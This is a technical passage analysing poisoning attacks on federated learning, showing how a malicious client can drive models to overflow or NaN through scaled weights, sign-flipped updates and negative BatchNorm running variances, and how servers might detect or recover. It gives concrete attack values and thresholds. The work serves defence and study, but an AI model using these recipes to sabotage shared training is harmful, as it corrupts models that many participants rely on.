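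An attacker needs weights as large as $10^{20}$ only in a shallow network. In a network with $L$ layers and no biases or normalisation layers, multiplying every layer's weights by $c$ multiplies the scores by $c^L$. If the honest model's scores are around 10, pushing them past the float32 limit takes a factor of about $3 \times 10^{12}$ in a three-layer network, but only about 5,700 in a ten-layer network and about 75 in a twenty-layer network. In float16, a factor of 2.4 is enough for ten layers. A server that rejects only absurdly large parameters could easily accept such values. Normalisation layers change this calculation because they rescale the activations between layers.

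Half-precision training has some protection against overflow because, according to PyTorch, graphics processors typically keep the running sum in float32 when they multiply float16 matrices. Some round partial sums to float16 for speed, which can give Inf even when the final result would have fitted. Converting an upload to float16 to save bandwidth can also cause overflow, since a weight of 70,000 is finite in float32 but becomes Inf in float16. A check for non-finite values has to come after any such conversion.

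### What a stabilised softmax prevents

Softmax gives class $i$, with score (or logit) $z_i$, the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

Computed literally, this overflows for any logit above 88.7 in float32 or 11.0 in float16. An attacker would only have to multiply logits of about 10 by nine to break the float32 version. The remedy is to subtract the largest logit, $m$, from all of them, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Online normalizer calculation for softmax* (2018) states that all major deep-learning frameworks do this. For the loss, a further rearrangement gives the logarithm directly, as an appendix to *TwinTURBO* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning, sets out:

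$$\log p_i = z_i - m - \log \sum_j e^{z_j - m} .$$

No exponent is now positive, so no exponential can overflow. One term of the sum is always $e^0 = 1$, so the formula never takes the logarithm of zero. Blanchard, Higham and Higham show that the shift loses little accuracy, and that any term that rounds to zero was too small to matter.

All of this assumes that the logits are finite. With two classes and float32 arithmetic, the loss comes out as follows.

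| Logit of the correct class | Logit of the other class | Literal softmax, then logarithm | Stabilised formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | NaN | 0 |
| 0 | 100 | Inf | 100 |
| $-10^{30}$ | $10^{30}$ | Inf | $2 \times 10^{30}$ |
| −Inf | 0 | Inf | Inf |
| 0 | Inf | Inf | NaN |
| NaN | 0 | NaN | NaN |

In the first row, the literal formula gives NaN for a confident, correct prediction because it divides Inf by Inf. The stabilised formula handles every pair of finite logits in the table. It does not correct an Inf from an earlier layer, and when the logit for the wrong class is infinite, it gives NaN where the literal formula gives Inf. An attacker therefore needs much larger weights to cause a NaN loss with the stabilised formula, but can still do so.

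Some programs still use a hand-written loss, and a federated client that did so would be much easier to break. A common version multiplies the logarithm of each class's probability by 1 for the correct class and by 0 for the others, then adds the products. If a wrong class's probability rounds to zero, the program computes 0 × −Inf, and the loss is NaN. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) describes a program whose hand-written loss turned to NaN. The suggested fix was to add a small constant to avoid the undefined expression, but the paper recommends the framework's built-in loss, which combines softmax and cross-entropy.

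Gradients can overflow even when the loss is finite, because the client computes the gradient for an early layer by multiplying backwards through the weights of all the later layers. The client then takes a step of infinite size and returns Inf or NaN. Every honest client may do this in the same round, so a server that checks for non-finite uploads at that point would flag all of them and could pass only the attacker, whose own upload was finite.

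### A reversed average that grows out of range

The slowest route needs no extreme number at the start. In the earlier example with a quadratic loss, here $w^2$, an attacker that sent −100 times the honest mean multiplied the average update by −4.05, and the error grew 1.405-fold a round. Suppose now that honest training halves the error each round instead of removing a tenth of it, so the honest mean update is $-0.5w$. The attacked round gives

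$$w_{t+1} = w_t + (-4.05)(-0.5\,w_t) = 3.025\,w_t .$$

Better honest training therefore makes the model diverge faster, because it gives the attacker a larger correction to reverse. Starting from an error of 1, the limits fall in these rounds:

| First round in which | Honest training halves the error | Honest training removes a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| The parameter passes the float16 limit | 11 | 33 |
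| The squared loss passes the float32 limit | 41 | 131 |
| The attacker's update passes the float32 limit | 78 | 256 |
| The parameter would pass the float32 limit | 81 | 261 |

The loss overflows in about half as many rounds as the parameter because squaring doubles the exponent. From round 41 the clients report a loss of Inf, but they can still train because the gradient of $w^2$ is $2w$, which is still finite. The attacker's update is 50 times the current error, so if clients upload in float32, it becomes Inf in round 78, three rounds before the parameter would have overflowed by itself. The average and the global model then become Inf too. When an honest client takes a gradient step from that model, it computes Inf − Inf, and its loss is NaN from then on.

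The quadratic example shows the mechanism, but its numbers do not carry over to a real network, and a classifier may behave differently. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus 1 for the correct class, or minus 0 for any other, so its size never exceeds 1. In a classifier with a single linear layer and inputs of limited size, this bounds the honest updates. Reversing them adds at most a fixed amount to the error each round, which is too slow to make the model overflow in practice. In deeper networks, the gradient for one layer also contains the weights of the others. In the simplified network used above, doubling every weight doubles the gradient if there are two layers and quadruples it if there are three, as long as the model keeps misclassifying examples. Growth can then be exponential or faster.

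A client can also drive growth that doesn't depend on the honest gradients. *Beyond Parameter Space* (2026) defines a sign-flipping client as one that sends $-\alpha\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model it has just trained and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Suppose a server averages such uploads from ten equal clients, and the honest models stay close to $w_t$. The new global model is then roughly

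$$(0.9 - 0.1\alpha)\,w_t .$$

For $\alpha$ above 19, the parameters grow and change sign every round. With $\alpha = 30$ they grow 2.1-fold each round, so a weight of 0.1 would pass the float32 limit in round 123. The forward pass of the ten-layer network would overflow much sooner, after about 12 rounds, because by then each layer's weights have grown more than 5,700-fold. Honest training would partly offset this growth, but bounded gradients cannot offset exponential growth for long.

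### Why training does not recover from NaN

Suppose the attacker makes the whole global model NaN in one round and then leaves. An honest client that receives this model gets a NaN loss even on good data. Its gradients are also NaN, and so are its weights after the step $w \leftarrow w - \eta g$. The weights would stay NaN even if the gradient were zero, since NaN minus zero is NaN. Every other client returns NaN for the same reason. The server then has no finite values to combine, so switching from the average to a median at this stage would not recover the model.

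*DeepStability* (2022), a study of numerical bugs in deep-learning libraries, found that interfaces such as Keras kept training after the loss and gradients had become NaN. Some mixed-precision training tools skip a step when the gradient is not finite. This protects a good model from one bad batch, but a client that starts from a NaN model would skip every step and send the same NaN model back.

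Honest training can repair the model while its parameters are still finite, at least in the quadratic example. If the attacker leaves after round 10, the error is about 64,000, and honest training that halves it each round brings it below 1 in 16 rounds. If the attacker leaves after round 77, recovery takes 123 rounds, even though the clients have reported an infinite loss since round 41. If the attacker stays through round 78, the model never recovers. An operator who sees an infinite loss should therefore check whether the parameters are still finite before discarding the model.

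Rounding can make damage last even when all the values are finite. Suppose the attacker sets an output bias, the constant that a classifier adds to one class's logit, to one million. The gradient for this bias is at most 1 in size, so with a learning rate of 0.01, an honest client's step changes it by at most 0.01. Neighbouring float32 numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so the result rounds back to one million and the bias never changes, however many steps the client takes. Other weights could slowly compensate, and weight decay, which shrinks parameters in proportion to their size, would eventually bring the bias down. With plain gradient descent, the model could keep predicting that class for a very long time.

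The reliable way to recover from a NaN model is to restore a checkpoint, a saved copy of an earlier model. Training then resumes from finite values, but the progress made since the checkpoint is lost. A server that keeps momentum or other optimiser state between rounds must restore that as well, or any NaN left in it will spread back into the model at the next step. TensorFlow's *tff.learning.templates.build_apply_optimizer_finalizer* (2024) describes a server that, by default, rejects a combined update containing a non-finite value and keeps the previous round's model and optimiser state.

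Discarding the whole round when the average contains NaN keeps the model finite but also loses the honest clients' work for that round. An attacker that takes part in every round could stop training by sending NaN each time. Testing each upload separately would let the server drop the attacker's upload and keep the rest. Restoring a checkpoint by hand has a similar weakness, since the attacker can send NaN again the next time the server picks it.

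The age of the checkpoint matters most when the model has diverged gradually. In the quadratic example, a checkpoint from round 75 contains only finite values, but its error is about $10^{36}$. A server that restores the latest finite checkpoint would resume from that error. A better approach is to test checkpoints on trusted data and restore one from before the loss began to rise.

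## What normalisation layers do with poisoned values

The overflow calculations for deep networks did not include the rescaling that normalisation layers apply to activations. This rescaling sometimes helps the attacker and sometimes hinders it. The server averages BatchNorm's stored variances along with everything else, and one bad variance can make a model predict NaN even if its weights are sound. During training, however, BatchNorm cancels the scale of the weights before it, so it can absorb a factor that would make a plain network overflow. Most of these effects are derived from the layers' formulas, but users on PyTorch's forum have also reported a few of them in non-federated training.

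### A negative running variance

A variance is a mean of squares, so it cannot be negative, but the server averages running variances like any other numbers. Take ten clients of equal weight and one channel of one BatchNorm layer. Nine clients send a running variance of 1 and the tenth sends −19. The new global value is

$$\frac{9 \times 1 - 19}{10} = -1 .$$

The attacker changes one number and none of the trained weights. During evaluation, the layer then divides by $\sqrt{-1 + 0.00001}$, which is NaN, so the channel's whole output is NaN. The next layer sums its input channels, so every score becomes NaN.

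To make the averaged variance negative, a client with weight $p$ has to send a value below $-(1/p - 1)$ times the honest variance. That is −9 times the honest variance for one client in ten and −99 times for one in a hundred. The same threshold applies to reversing the direction of training. Adding the constant $\epsilon$ makes a negative average positive only if it lies between −0.00001 and zero.

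PyTorch's BatchNorm module doesn't check whether a running variance is negative, either when a client loads the global model or when the layer runs. In *Batchnorm2d outputs NaN*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user training an image autoencoder on one machine recomputed the layer by hand and traced NaN outputs to negative running variances. Nobody in the thread established how the variances had become negative, though one suspected cause was a faulty routine in a GPU library. The user's finding confirms the last step of the derivation, from negative variance to NaN, in a case with no attacker.

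A server can reject negative variances. If clients upload differences from the global model, the server must add the stored variance to each difference before checking the sign, because an honest difference is negative whenever the variance has fallen. The check does not catch large false values. If one of ten clients sends a variance of $10^{12}$, the average is about $10^{11}$, and in evaluation the layer divides its activations by about 316,000. Its output is then almost exactly $\beta$ for every input, and the model gives nearly the same answer to everything without producing a NaN. A sign check does not work for running means, which can legitimately be positive or negative.

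### Attacks that reach the variance by accident

An attacker can corrupt running variances without knowing they exist. Many attacks apply one operation to the whole upload, and a `state_dict` upload includes the buffers that store those variances.

If one client in ten sends $-\alpha\theta$, like the sign-flipping client in *Beyond Parameter Space*, the average running variance is $0.9 - 0.1\alpha$ times its honest value, the same factor as for the weights. It is negative when $\alpha$ is above 9, and the threshold is lower in smaller federations. The paper trains DenseNet121 on tissue slides from five hospitals and EfficientNet on skin images from six centres, and both networks contain BatchNorm. A single flipping client would need an $\alpha$ above 4 with the five hospitals and above 5 with the six centres. With three flipping clients out of five, the threshold falls to 0.67, so a plain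 change of sign ($\alpha = 1$) would be enough. An experimenter who flips the whole `state_dict` may therefore blame reversed weights for a collapse that comes from taking the square root of a negative variance.

Flipping the sign of the update, rather than of the whole model, is mainly a danger early in training. If local training raises a variance from 1 to $1 + d$ and one client in ten multiplies its update by $-\lambda$, the averaged variance becomes negative when $\lambda > 9 + 10/d$. This threshold is 9.2 when the variance rises from 1 to 50, but 1,009 late in training, when the variance might rise by only 1%.

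An attacker who boosts an update to plant a backdoor, which Zhang and colleagues list as the model replacement attack, can also turn a variance negative, even without flipping the update's sign. Suppose the boosting factor is 10 and local training lowers a running variance from 1 to 0.2. The attacker's update of −0.8 becomes −8, so it uploads a variance of −7. The nine honest clients send 0.2 each, and the average is −0.52. With this factor and number of clients, the average is negative whenever local training lowers the variance by more than about 53%. This is most likely in the first rounds, because PyTorch starts every running variance at 1 regardless of the data. A backdoor attacker wants the model to keep working, so it would have to leave the buffers out of the multiplication.

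Added noise is more likely to make a running variance negative when that variance is small. The malicious clients in *FedGreed* (2025) add Gaussian noise with a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.1 to their updates. If one client in ten also did this to its buffers, a running variance of 1 would be safe, because the noise would have to fall below −10 to make the average negative. A running variance of 0.1 would turn negative about once in 4,000 draws, and one of 0.01 about a quarter of the time. A negative variance in one channel is enough to produce NaN outputs, and ResNet-18, a common image network, has 4,800 such channels. If all of its running variances were 0.1, the client would make at least one negative in about 70% of rounds.

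*Beyond Parameter Space* also tests clients that send randomly initialised weights. A freshly initialised PyTorch model has running variances of 1, so averaging it in makes the statistics wrong but keeps the variances positive.

### Normal training loss, NaN in evaluation

In *Why Batch Normalization Damage Federated Learning on Non-IID Data?*, Wang, Shi and Chang (2023) write out the FedAvg equations for a network with BatchNorm, in which the running statistics never enter a gradient. Honest clients that receive a running variance of −1 therefore train as usual, report a normal loss and return good weights, but the same global model gives NaN when the server tests it.

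Training also repairs the variance. With PyTorch's default momentum of 0.1, a running variance that starts at $-a$ when the true variance is $v$ has the value

$$r_s = v - (v + a) \times 0.9^{\,s}$$

after $s$ local steps. For $a = v = 1$ the sequence is −0.8, −0.62, −0.46, −0.31, −0.18, −0.06, 0.04, so it turns positive at the seventh step. The evaluation output is then finite, but still about 4.8 times too large, because the layer divides by the square root of 0.04 instead of 1. After 20 steps the excess is about 15%.

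The number of steps grows with the logarithm of $a/v$, so larger displacements take only a little longer to repair. A variance of −100 takes 44 steps, and a variance of minus one million takes 132. A client that takes 300 local steps per round can therefore repair almost any finite value that an attacker is likely to send. It may then test its model after training and report a good score. The fault appears only in the freshly averaged model, which is what the server evaluates and releases. If clients take only one step per round, the NaN results last for seven rounds after the attacker has gone. An attacker that takes part in every round can make the variance negative again each time.

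Recovery is much slower if the developer sets PyTorch's momentum option to `None`. The layer then keeps a simple average over all batches so far, and the newest batch gets a weight of 1/n, where n is a stored count of batches. A variance of −1 then turns positive only once the model has seen as many new batches as it had seen before the attack. The count is a buffer, so a client can inflate it too. If it were set to a billion, each new batch would move the variance by about a billionth of the gap between the stored value and the batch's own variance.

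A NaN entry in the running statistics stays NaN, because 0.9 times NaN plus anything is NaN. An infinite running variance also stays infinite, although in evaluation it makes the layer output $\beta$ instead of NaN. Neither affects the training loss. An honest client can also cause this damage. A second user in *Batchnorm2d outputs NaN* found that a batch with infinite activations had corrupted a layer's running statistics during mixed-precision training. The tool that skips bad gradient steps protects the weights, but by then the forward pass has already updated the statistics. In FedAvg, that client would upload valid weights with NaN statistics, and every client would receive the NaN through the average.

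In another forum thread, *Performance highly degraded when eval() is activated in the test phase*, a user who trained in float16 had some running variances of around 90,000, which exceeded float16's limit and became Inf. Training looked normal, but evaluation was wrong until the user kept the BatchNorm layers in float32.

Running the same validation data through the model in training mode can show whether the stored statistics are causing the problem. The user who started *Batch norm instability* did this with a ResNet-50 and got normal results, which suggested that the moving averages were the cause. The test should use a copy of the model, because a forward pass in training mode changes the stored statistics.

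Repairing damaged running statistics does not require an old checkpoint. PyTorch can reset the running mean to 0 and the running variance to 1, and fresh batches can then supply new values. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015), which introduced the layer, computes the evaluation statistics after training by averaging over many training batches. But a federated server has no training data, so it needs a small trusted dataset or must ask the clients, including the malicious one, for new statistics.

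Some variants of federated learning keep batch-normalisation statistics out of the shared average. Wang and colleagues describe SiloBN, in which each client keeps its own means and variances, and FedBN, in which it also keeps its own $\gamma$ and $\beta$. A malicious client has no shared variance to poison in either variant, though it can still attack the weights that are still shared.

### When training uses the stored statistics

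Poisoned running statistics affect training as well as evaluation if clients also normalise their training batches with the stored values, as in Federated BatchNorm, the method that Guerraoui and colleagues propose for clients with non-IID data. A running variance of −1 then gives every honest client a NaN loss on its first batch. The weights are NaN after one step, so resetting the statistics no longer repairs the model.

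Federated BatchNorm has some accidental protection. When the server averages the variances, it adds a term for how far apart the clients' running means are. This term is never negative, and with a momentum of 0.1 it is about ten times the mean squared distance. Suppose the honest clients have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and a malicious client multiplies both its mean and its variance by −19. The plain average of the variances is −1, but the means are so far apart that the extra term is about 360. The resulting variance of about 359 shrinks the activations 19-fold but doesn't produce a NaN. If the client instead sends an honest mean and a variance of −19, the extra term is close to zero, so the averaged variance stays negative and produces a NaN.

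BatchNorm layers are more exposed to poisoned statistics when they are frozen. Developers who fine-tune a pretrained network often keep these layers in evaluation mode, which stops the running statistics from updating, according to PyTorch's documentation. A negative variance then causes NaN in training as well as in evaluation, and more local steps won't repair it. The frozen statistics are still in the `state_dict`, so a server that averages everything will accept a malicious client's changes to them, even though honest clients never change them. The server could avoid this by keeping its own copy of the statistics.

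FixBN, a method that Guerraoui and colleagues compare with their own, trains with batch statistics at first and later switches to the averaged running statistics. Until the switch, poisoned running statistics would affect only evaluation. If the last average before the switch contained a negative variance, every client would get a NaN loss in the next round.

### How normalisation hides a scaling attack

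Let $u$ be a layer's input and $W$ its weights, with BatchNorm directly after it. Multiplying $W$ by a positive number $a$ multiplies the layer's outputs, their batch mean and their standard deviation by $a$, so $a$ cancels in the division:

$$\mathrm{BN}((aW)u) = \mathrm{BN}(Wu) .$$

Multiplying the weights before a BatchNorm layer by a positive constant $a$ leaves the layer's output unchanged, apart from the effects of $\epsilon$ and rounding. Ioffe and Szegedy state this for any scalar, but a negative $a$ flips the sign of the normalised values. They also show that the gradient with respect to the enlarged weights is $1/a$ of its former size, so larger weights receive smaller gradients, which restrains further growth. In one of their tests, an image network without BatchNorm reached infinite parameters at five times its usual learning rate, while the version with BatchNorm trained well.

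A malicious client can use the same property to stop a layer learning without changing the training loss. At a learning rate of 0.01, a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 0.01 normally changes by 0.0001 per step, or 0.1% of its value. If one client in ten uploads 9,991 times the honest weights for the layer, averaging multiplies the layer's weights by 1,000. The weight becomes 100 and the step shrinks to 0.0000001. Neighbouring float32 numbers near 100 are about 0.000008 apart, so the step is lost to rounding and the weight doesn't change. The other layers can still adapt, so the loss may keep falling for a while.

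Shrinking the weights takes smaller submitted values and does more damage. One client in ten can multiply a layer's weights by 0.01 by sending −8.9 times the honest weights. The forward pass in training is again almost unchanged, but the gradient is about 100 times larger. In the example, the weight is now 0.001 and the next step is about 0.01, ten times the weight, so one step of honest training overwrites what the layer had learned. The new weights are larger, so their gradients are smaller, and the layer may learn again from there.

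The cancellation works only with batch statistics. In evaluation the means and variances are constants, so BatchNorm is a linear function and scaling errors multiply from layer to layer. Suppose a client scales its whole upload so that every averaged number, including the running statistics, is $a$ times its honest value. A variance should grow by $a^2$ when the weights grow by $a$, but the stored variance grows only by $a$, so it is too small. Each normalised layer then multiplies the size of its input by an extra $a$ from the weights and another $a$ from $\gamma$, and divides by only an extra $\sqrt{a}$, which leaves a gain of roughly $a^{1.5}$ per layer.

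With nine such layers and an ordinary output layer, the scores in evaluation grow by a factor of about $a^{14.5}$. Scores that start around 10 exceed the float32 limit when $a$ is about 390, compared with 5,700 for the ten-layer network without normalisation. BatchNorm therefore makes it easier for this attack to cause overflow in evaluation. In training, the scores grow by only $a^2$, or about 150,000-fold at the same $a$. Nothing overflows and the predicted classes hardly change, but the training loss would be very high because each mistake adds far more to it.

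*FedPerturb* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on the weights before BatchNorm layers. The malicious client multiplies a small part of its update by a negative number, as large in magnitude as possible while keeping the whole update within, say, 1.5 times its original length. BatchNorm helps the attacker because its running statistics can change by large amounts, which lengthens the original update and so permits a larger multiplier. In the first round, a ResNet-18 update has a length of about 400 with the statistics and about 20 without them. If the chosen part has a length of 1 and the limit is 1.5 times, the paper's formula gives a maximum factor of about 447 with the statistics and 22 without them.

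Jin and colleagues then argue that the attack is self-reinforcing. Enlarged weights raise the variance by the square of the factor, which lengthens the next update and so permits a larger factor. This is consistent with Ioffe and Szegedy, because the growth comes from the attacker's rule for choosing the factor, while the honest gradients on those weights shrink. A server that measured the length of the trained weights separately from the statistics would remove most of the extra room.

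### Where the protection ends

BatchNorm applies its parameters $\gamma$ and $\beta$ after the division, so nothing in the same layer cancels them. A later normalised layer removes a factor common to both, but nothing follows the last BatchNorm layer to do this. The output layer usually has no normalisation either. With 512 features of about 1, output weights of $10^{37}$ make the scores infinite and the loss NaN. An attacker who knows the architecture can therefore ignore every BatchNorm layer and poison the output layer directly.

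Normalisation also fails if the numbers overflow before the division. If finite float32 activations exceed about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, their squares overflow, so the layer divides by infinity and outputs $\beta$ for every example. The loss is finite, but no information gets through, and the running variance becomes Inf and stays Inf. If the activations are already infinite, subtracting the mean gives Inf − Inf, and the output is NaN. When a client has scaled all the weights, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by $a$, activations in the middle of the network grow by $a^2$ and their squares by $a^4$, so the squares start to overflow at an $a$ of about four billion.

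Rounding can destroy the information at much smaller values. Ioffe and Szegedy point out that a bias just before BatchNorm has no effect, since subtracting the mean removes it. In float32, however, adding a bias of $10^8$ to an activation of 1 gives exactly $10^8$, because neighbouring float32 numbers near $10^8$ are 8 apart. Activations this small all round to the same value, so the layer outputs $\beta$ for every example. Honest clients' gradient descent does not reduce the bias, because the bias's gradient through BatchNorm is zero. Many networks leave this bias out as redundant, which also happens to prevent this failure.

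Normalisation does not remove a NaN and can spread it. During training, batch normalisation computes each channel's mean over the whole batch, so one NaN activation makes that channel's output NaN for every example. During evaluation, it uses a stored mean instead, so a NaN from one faulty image affects only that image.

### Layer and group normalisation

Layer and group normalisation have no running statistics to poison, and the variance they compute from each example is never negative, apart from rounding. With these layers, a poisoned model fails in training as well as in evaluation, so an honest client sees the failure in its training loss. Developers often choose these layers for other reasons. Wang and Li (2025) note in *Hear No Evil* that federated systems commonly avoid BatchNorm because it harms training efficiency and stability.

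Both layers cancel a common factor in the preceding weights, in training and in evaluation. In a plain stack of ten layers with layer normalisation after each of the first nine, scaling every parameter by $a$ multiplies the scores by about $a^2$ in both modes, instead of $a^{14.5}$ in evaluation.

Layer and group normalisation differ from BatchNorm when the attacker enlarges a single feature. BatchNorm normalises each feature separately, so in training the factor cancels. In layer normalisation, the enlarged feature dominates the mean and variance that all the features share. If one of 768 features grows to a million while the others stay at about 1, its normalised value is about 27.7, whatever the input. The others all come out near −0.036, and the differences between them shrink to about 0.00003. A single poisoned row of weights can therefore leave the whole layer with an output that barely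 varies with the input. In group normalisation, the same attack affects only the group that contains the enlarged channel. A NaN likewise spreads to all the features of the example in layer normalisation, but only to one group in group normalisation.

Half precision is the other weak point, because in float16 the square of any activation that lies 256 or more from the mean overflows to Inf. If the software also sums the squares in float16, the sum over 768 features overflows once their typical deviation passes 9.2. The variance is then Inf, and the layer outputs $\beta$. Some code computes the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which gives NaN if both are infinite. BatchNorm has the same weakness when it computes in float16.

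Higher precision inside the layer prevents this. According to a reply in *Batchnorm2d outputs NaN*, PyTorch's automatic mixed precision already runs BatchNorm in float32. But if the preceding layer outputs float16, any value above 65,504 becomes Inf before normalisation starts, and converting it to float32 does not restore the original value.

### Symptoms by layer

The entries below are derivations. Except where noted in a row, they assume that arithmetic is in float32, that BatchNorm uses batch statistics in training and stored statistics in evaluation, and that there is only one attack.

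| Layer | Poisoned quantity | Symptom in training | Symptom in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchNorm | Running variance below −0.00001 | None; the variance recovers over the local steps | NaN until the variance is positive, then outputs too large for a while |
| BatchNorm | NaN in the running mean or variance | None; the entry stays NaN | NaN until someone resets the statistics |
| BatchNorm | Running variance very large or Inf | None | Nearly the same output for every input; permanent if Inf |
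| BatchNorm, frozen or Federated BatchNorm | Negative running variance | NaN loss on the first batch | NaN |
| BatchNorm | Preceding weights multiplied by a large factor | Normal loss at first, but the layer hardly learns | Outputs too large until the running variance catches up |
| BatchNorm | Preceding weights shrunk towards zero | Normal loss on the first batch, then a jump | Nearly constant output until the statistics catch up |
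| Layer normalisation | One feature's weights made very large | High loss; the other features carry almost no information | Same as in training |
| Group normalisation | One channel's weights made very large | Loss of information in one group | Same as in training |
| Layer or group normalisation in float16 | Weights that push activations 256 or more from the mean | Constant output or NaN, depending on the variance formula | Same as in training |
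| Any of the three | NaN in $\gamma$ or $\beta$ | NaN loss | NaN |
| Output layer without normalisation | Very large weights | Very high loss, or NaN after overflow | Same as in training |

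## Experiments on undefended averaging

Few published experiments test plain averaging with exactly one malicious client. Most researchers in this area want to compare defences, so they let between a tenth and a quarter of the clients attack and include the mean as a baseline. How far their results apply to a single attacker depends on the attack. One malicious client can have the same effect as five by sending a larger update, unless it has to keep its update within the normal range.

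### Five attackers among twenty clients

In Li and colleagues' main tests, five of the 20 clients were malicious, and all 20 took part in every round. The researchers trained a two-layer network on MNIST and a small image transformer on CIFAR-10, running FedAvg for 600 rounds with 50 local steps per client per round. They divided the training images at random for the IID tests, and so unevenly for the non-IID tests that some clients had no images of certain classes. The table gives the plain mean's test accuracy in per cent.

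| Attack by 5 of 20 clients | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.13 | 96.87 | 80.19 | 63.35 |
| Inner product manipulation, $\epsilon = 0.5$ | 97.83 | 96.36 | 76.18 | 56.89 |
| "A Little Is Enough" (ALIE) | 97.87 | 96.91 | 78.10 | 58.89 |
| Label flipping | 97.66 | 87.02 | 69.45 | 51.60 |
| Inner product manipulation, $\epsilon = 100$ | 11.35 | 11.35 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
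| Sign flipping | 11.35 | 8.92 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Noise | 11.35 | 9.80 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

Three of the six attacks did mild damage, never lowering accuracy by more than 12 points. The other three always caused total failure, reducing accuracy to about 10%.

The earlier formula predicts this split for inner product manipulation. With five attackers and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the average update has the same direction as the honest mean and 62.5% of its size, so training is slower but still works. With $\epsilon = 100$, the average becomes −24.25 times the honest mean.

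The noise attackers add random numbers with mean and variance 0.1 to their updates. With five attackers among 20 clients, this raises every parameter by an average of 0.025 per round. If the honest clients' updates did not counteract this, every parameter would rise by 15 over the 600 rounds, whereas most weights in a network like this are well below 1.

The damage from sign flipping is harder to explain, because reversing a typical update once does little harm to an average. Under FedSGD, where clients send a single gradient, mean aggregation with five sign-flipping clients still reached 95.19% accuracy on MNIST and 57.62% on CIFAR-10 with IID data. Under FedAvg, the same attack reduced both models to about 10%, probably because the attackers reverse the gradient at each of their 50 local steps and so increase the loss over all 50 steps before uploading.

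On a quadratic loss, one client that reverses its gradient steps can make training diverge if clients take many steps per round. Suppose each honest step removes a tenth of the error. Starting from an error of 1, 50 honest steps leave 0.005, while 50 reversed steps raise the error to 117. Averaging 19 honest clients with one such attacker gives an error of about 5.9, so a single client makes the error grow almost sixfold per round without scaling up its update. If clients take just one step per round, the same attacker only slows training, and the error falls to 0.91 instead of 0.9. A classifier's bounded gradients would slow the growth, but honest steps would still shrink as they approach a minimum, while reversed steps would not.

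*Blades* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark from an overlapping team, found the same contrast when the server used robust aggregation rules. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, sign flipping by as many as 18 of 60 clients had little effect under FedSGD, but nine were enough to disrupt four of the six rules under FedAvg. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found model poisoning in general more effective under FedSGD. However, their sign-flipping client reverses the finished update, so extra local steps do not strengthen its attack.

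### Reading a collapsed accuracy

Li and colleagues describe scores of around 10% as no better than random guessing. The exact figures suggest, more specifically, that the models gave the same answer to every image.

The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, including 1,135 ones, 980 zeros and 892 fives. A model that always predicts 1 therefore scores 11.35%, one that always predicts 0 scores 9.80%, and one that always predicts 5 scores 8.92%. All six collapsed MNIST scores in the table match one of these figures exactly. Four of them are 11.35%, which random guessing would almost never reach, because it would score about 10% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Some robust rules also collapsed in these tests, with scores that match the counts of sixes, sevens and eights.

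CIFAR-10 has exactly 1,000 test images in each class, so a model that predicts any single class for every image scores 10.00%. All six collapsed CIFAR-10 scores are exactly 10.00%. A model that guessed at random would get exactly that score about once in 75 attempts.

This is an interpretation of the scores, since Li and colleagues did not publish per-class predictions. It matters because a model whose outputs are all NaN also predicts the same class every time. In that case, `argmax` in both PyTorch and NumPy returns the first class, which on MNIST is the digit 0, so the accuracy would be 9.80%.

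Of the six MNIST scores, only the one for the noise attack on non-IID data fits that description. The models that scored 11.35% and 8.92% were probably badly wrong but still finite. A NaN in the score for a single class could make a model always choose that class, but one round of training would spread the NaN to the scores for all the other classes. This inference depends on the evaluation code, because PyTorch's `topk` function, which some programs use to compute accuracy, does not guarantee which of several equal entries it returns first.

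Even the 9.80% score need not mean NaN, because a finite model can predict 0 for every image as easily as any other digit. The noise attack could plausibly cause such a collapse without overflow. In a two-layer network with 100 hidden units and every weight set to 15, an image with 100 white pixels gives each class a score of about two million, far below the float32 limit. The random part of the noise makes the weights of one class slightly larger than the rest. Because every hidden unit is strongly positive for every image, that class always gets the highest score.

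On CIFAR-10, an experimenter cannot tell NaN from a finite collapse by accuracy alone, and has to check the parameters or record the unaltered loss.

Accuracy can also stay high when the loss shows a failure. In another test by Li and colleagues, which used FedSGD and non-IID MNIST data, three of 20 clients attacked a defence that the researchers had designed. After 4,000 rounds the loss had reached 100,000, but accuracy was still 92%. The researchers explain that the attack distorted the outputs without changing which was largest, and accuracy depends only on that. They cut off the plotted loss at 100,000, so an infinite loss would look the same on their graph.

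### From five attackers to one

The arithmetic of averaging implies that a single attacker could also cause the collapses seen under large inner product manipulation and noise. One client among 20 can produce exactly the same average as five clients with $\epsilon = 100$ by using an $\epsilon$ of 504. It can also match the combined noise of five clients by sending noise with five times the mean and variance. A single attacker doesn't need to match five clients, though. With the original noise settings, it would still raise every parameter by 3 over 600 rounds if nothing offset the increase, and with $\epsilon = 100$ it would still reverse the average.

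Li and colleagues tested a single attacker among 20 clients, using FedAvg on IID CIFAR-10 data. That one client was enough to make centred clipping and clustering, two rules that end by averaging, vulnerable to the noise, sign-flipping and large inner-product attacks. With five attackers, both rules did about as badly as the plain mean in most of these cases, so the plain mean is probably vulnerable to a single attacker too.

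The results for mild attacks do not apply to a single attacker in the same way. One attacker with $\epsilon = 0.5$ leaves the average at 92.5% of the honest mean, so it should reduce accuracy by less than the four points lost with five attackers on IID CIFAR-10.

ALIE depends even more on numbers. Each attacker sends the honest mean minus $z$ standard deviations in every parameter. With $n$ clients and $f$ attackers, Zhang and colleagues give the rule for choosing $z$ as the largest value that satisfies

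$$\phi(z) < \frac{n - \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor}{n - f} ,$$

where $\phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The idea is to leave enough honest clients further out than the attackers for the two groups together to form a majority. For five attackers among 20 clients, the right-hand side is 0.6 and $z$ is about 0.25. The average then moves by only about 0.06 standard deviations, which helps to explain why the mean survived.

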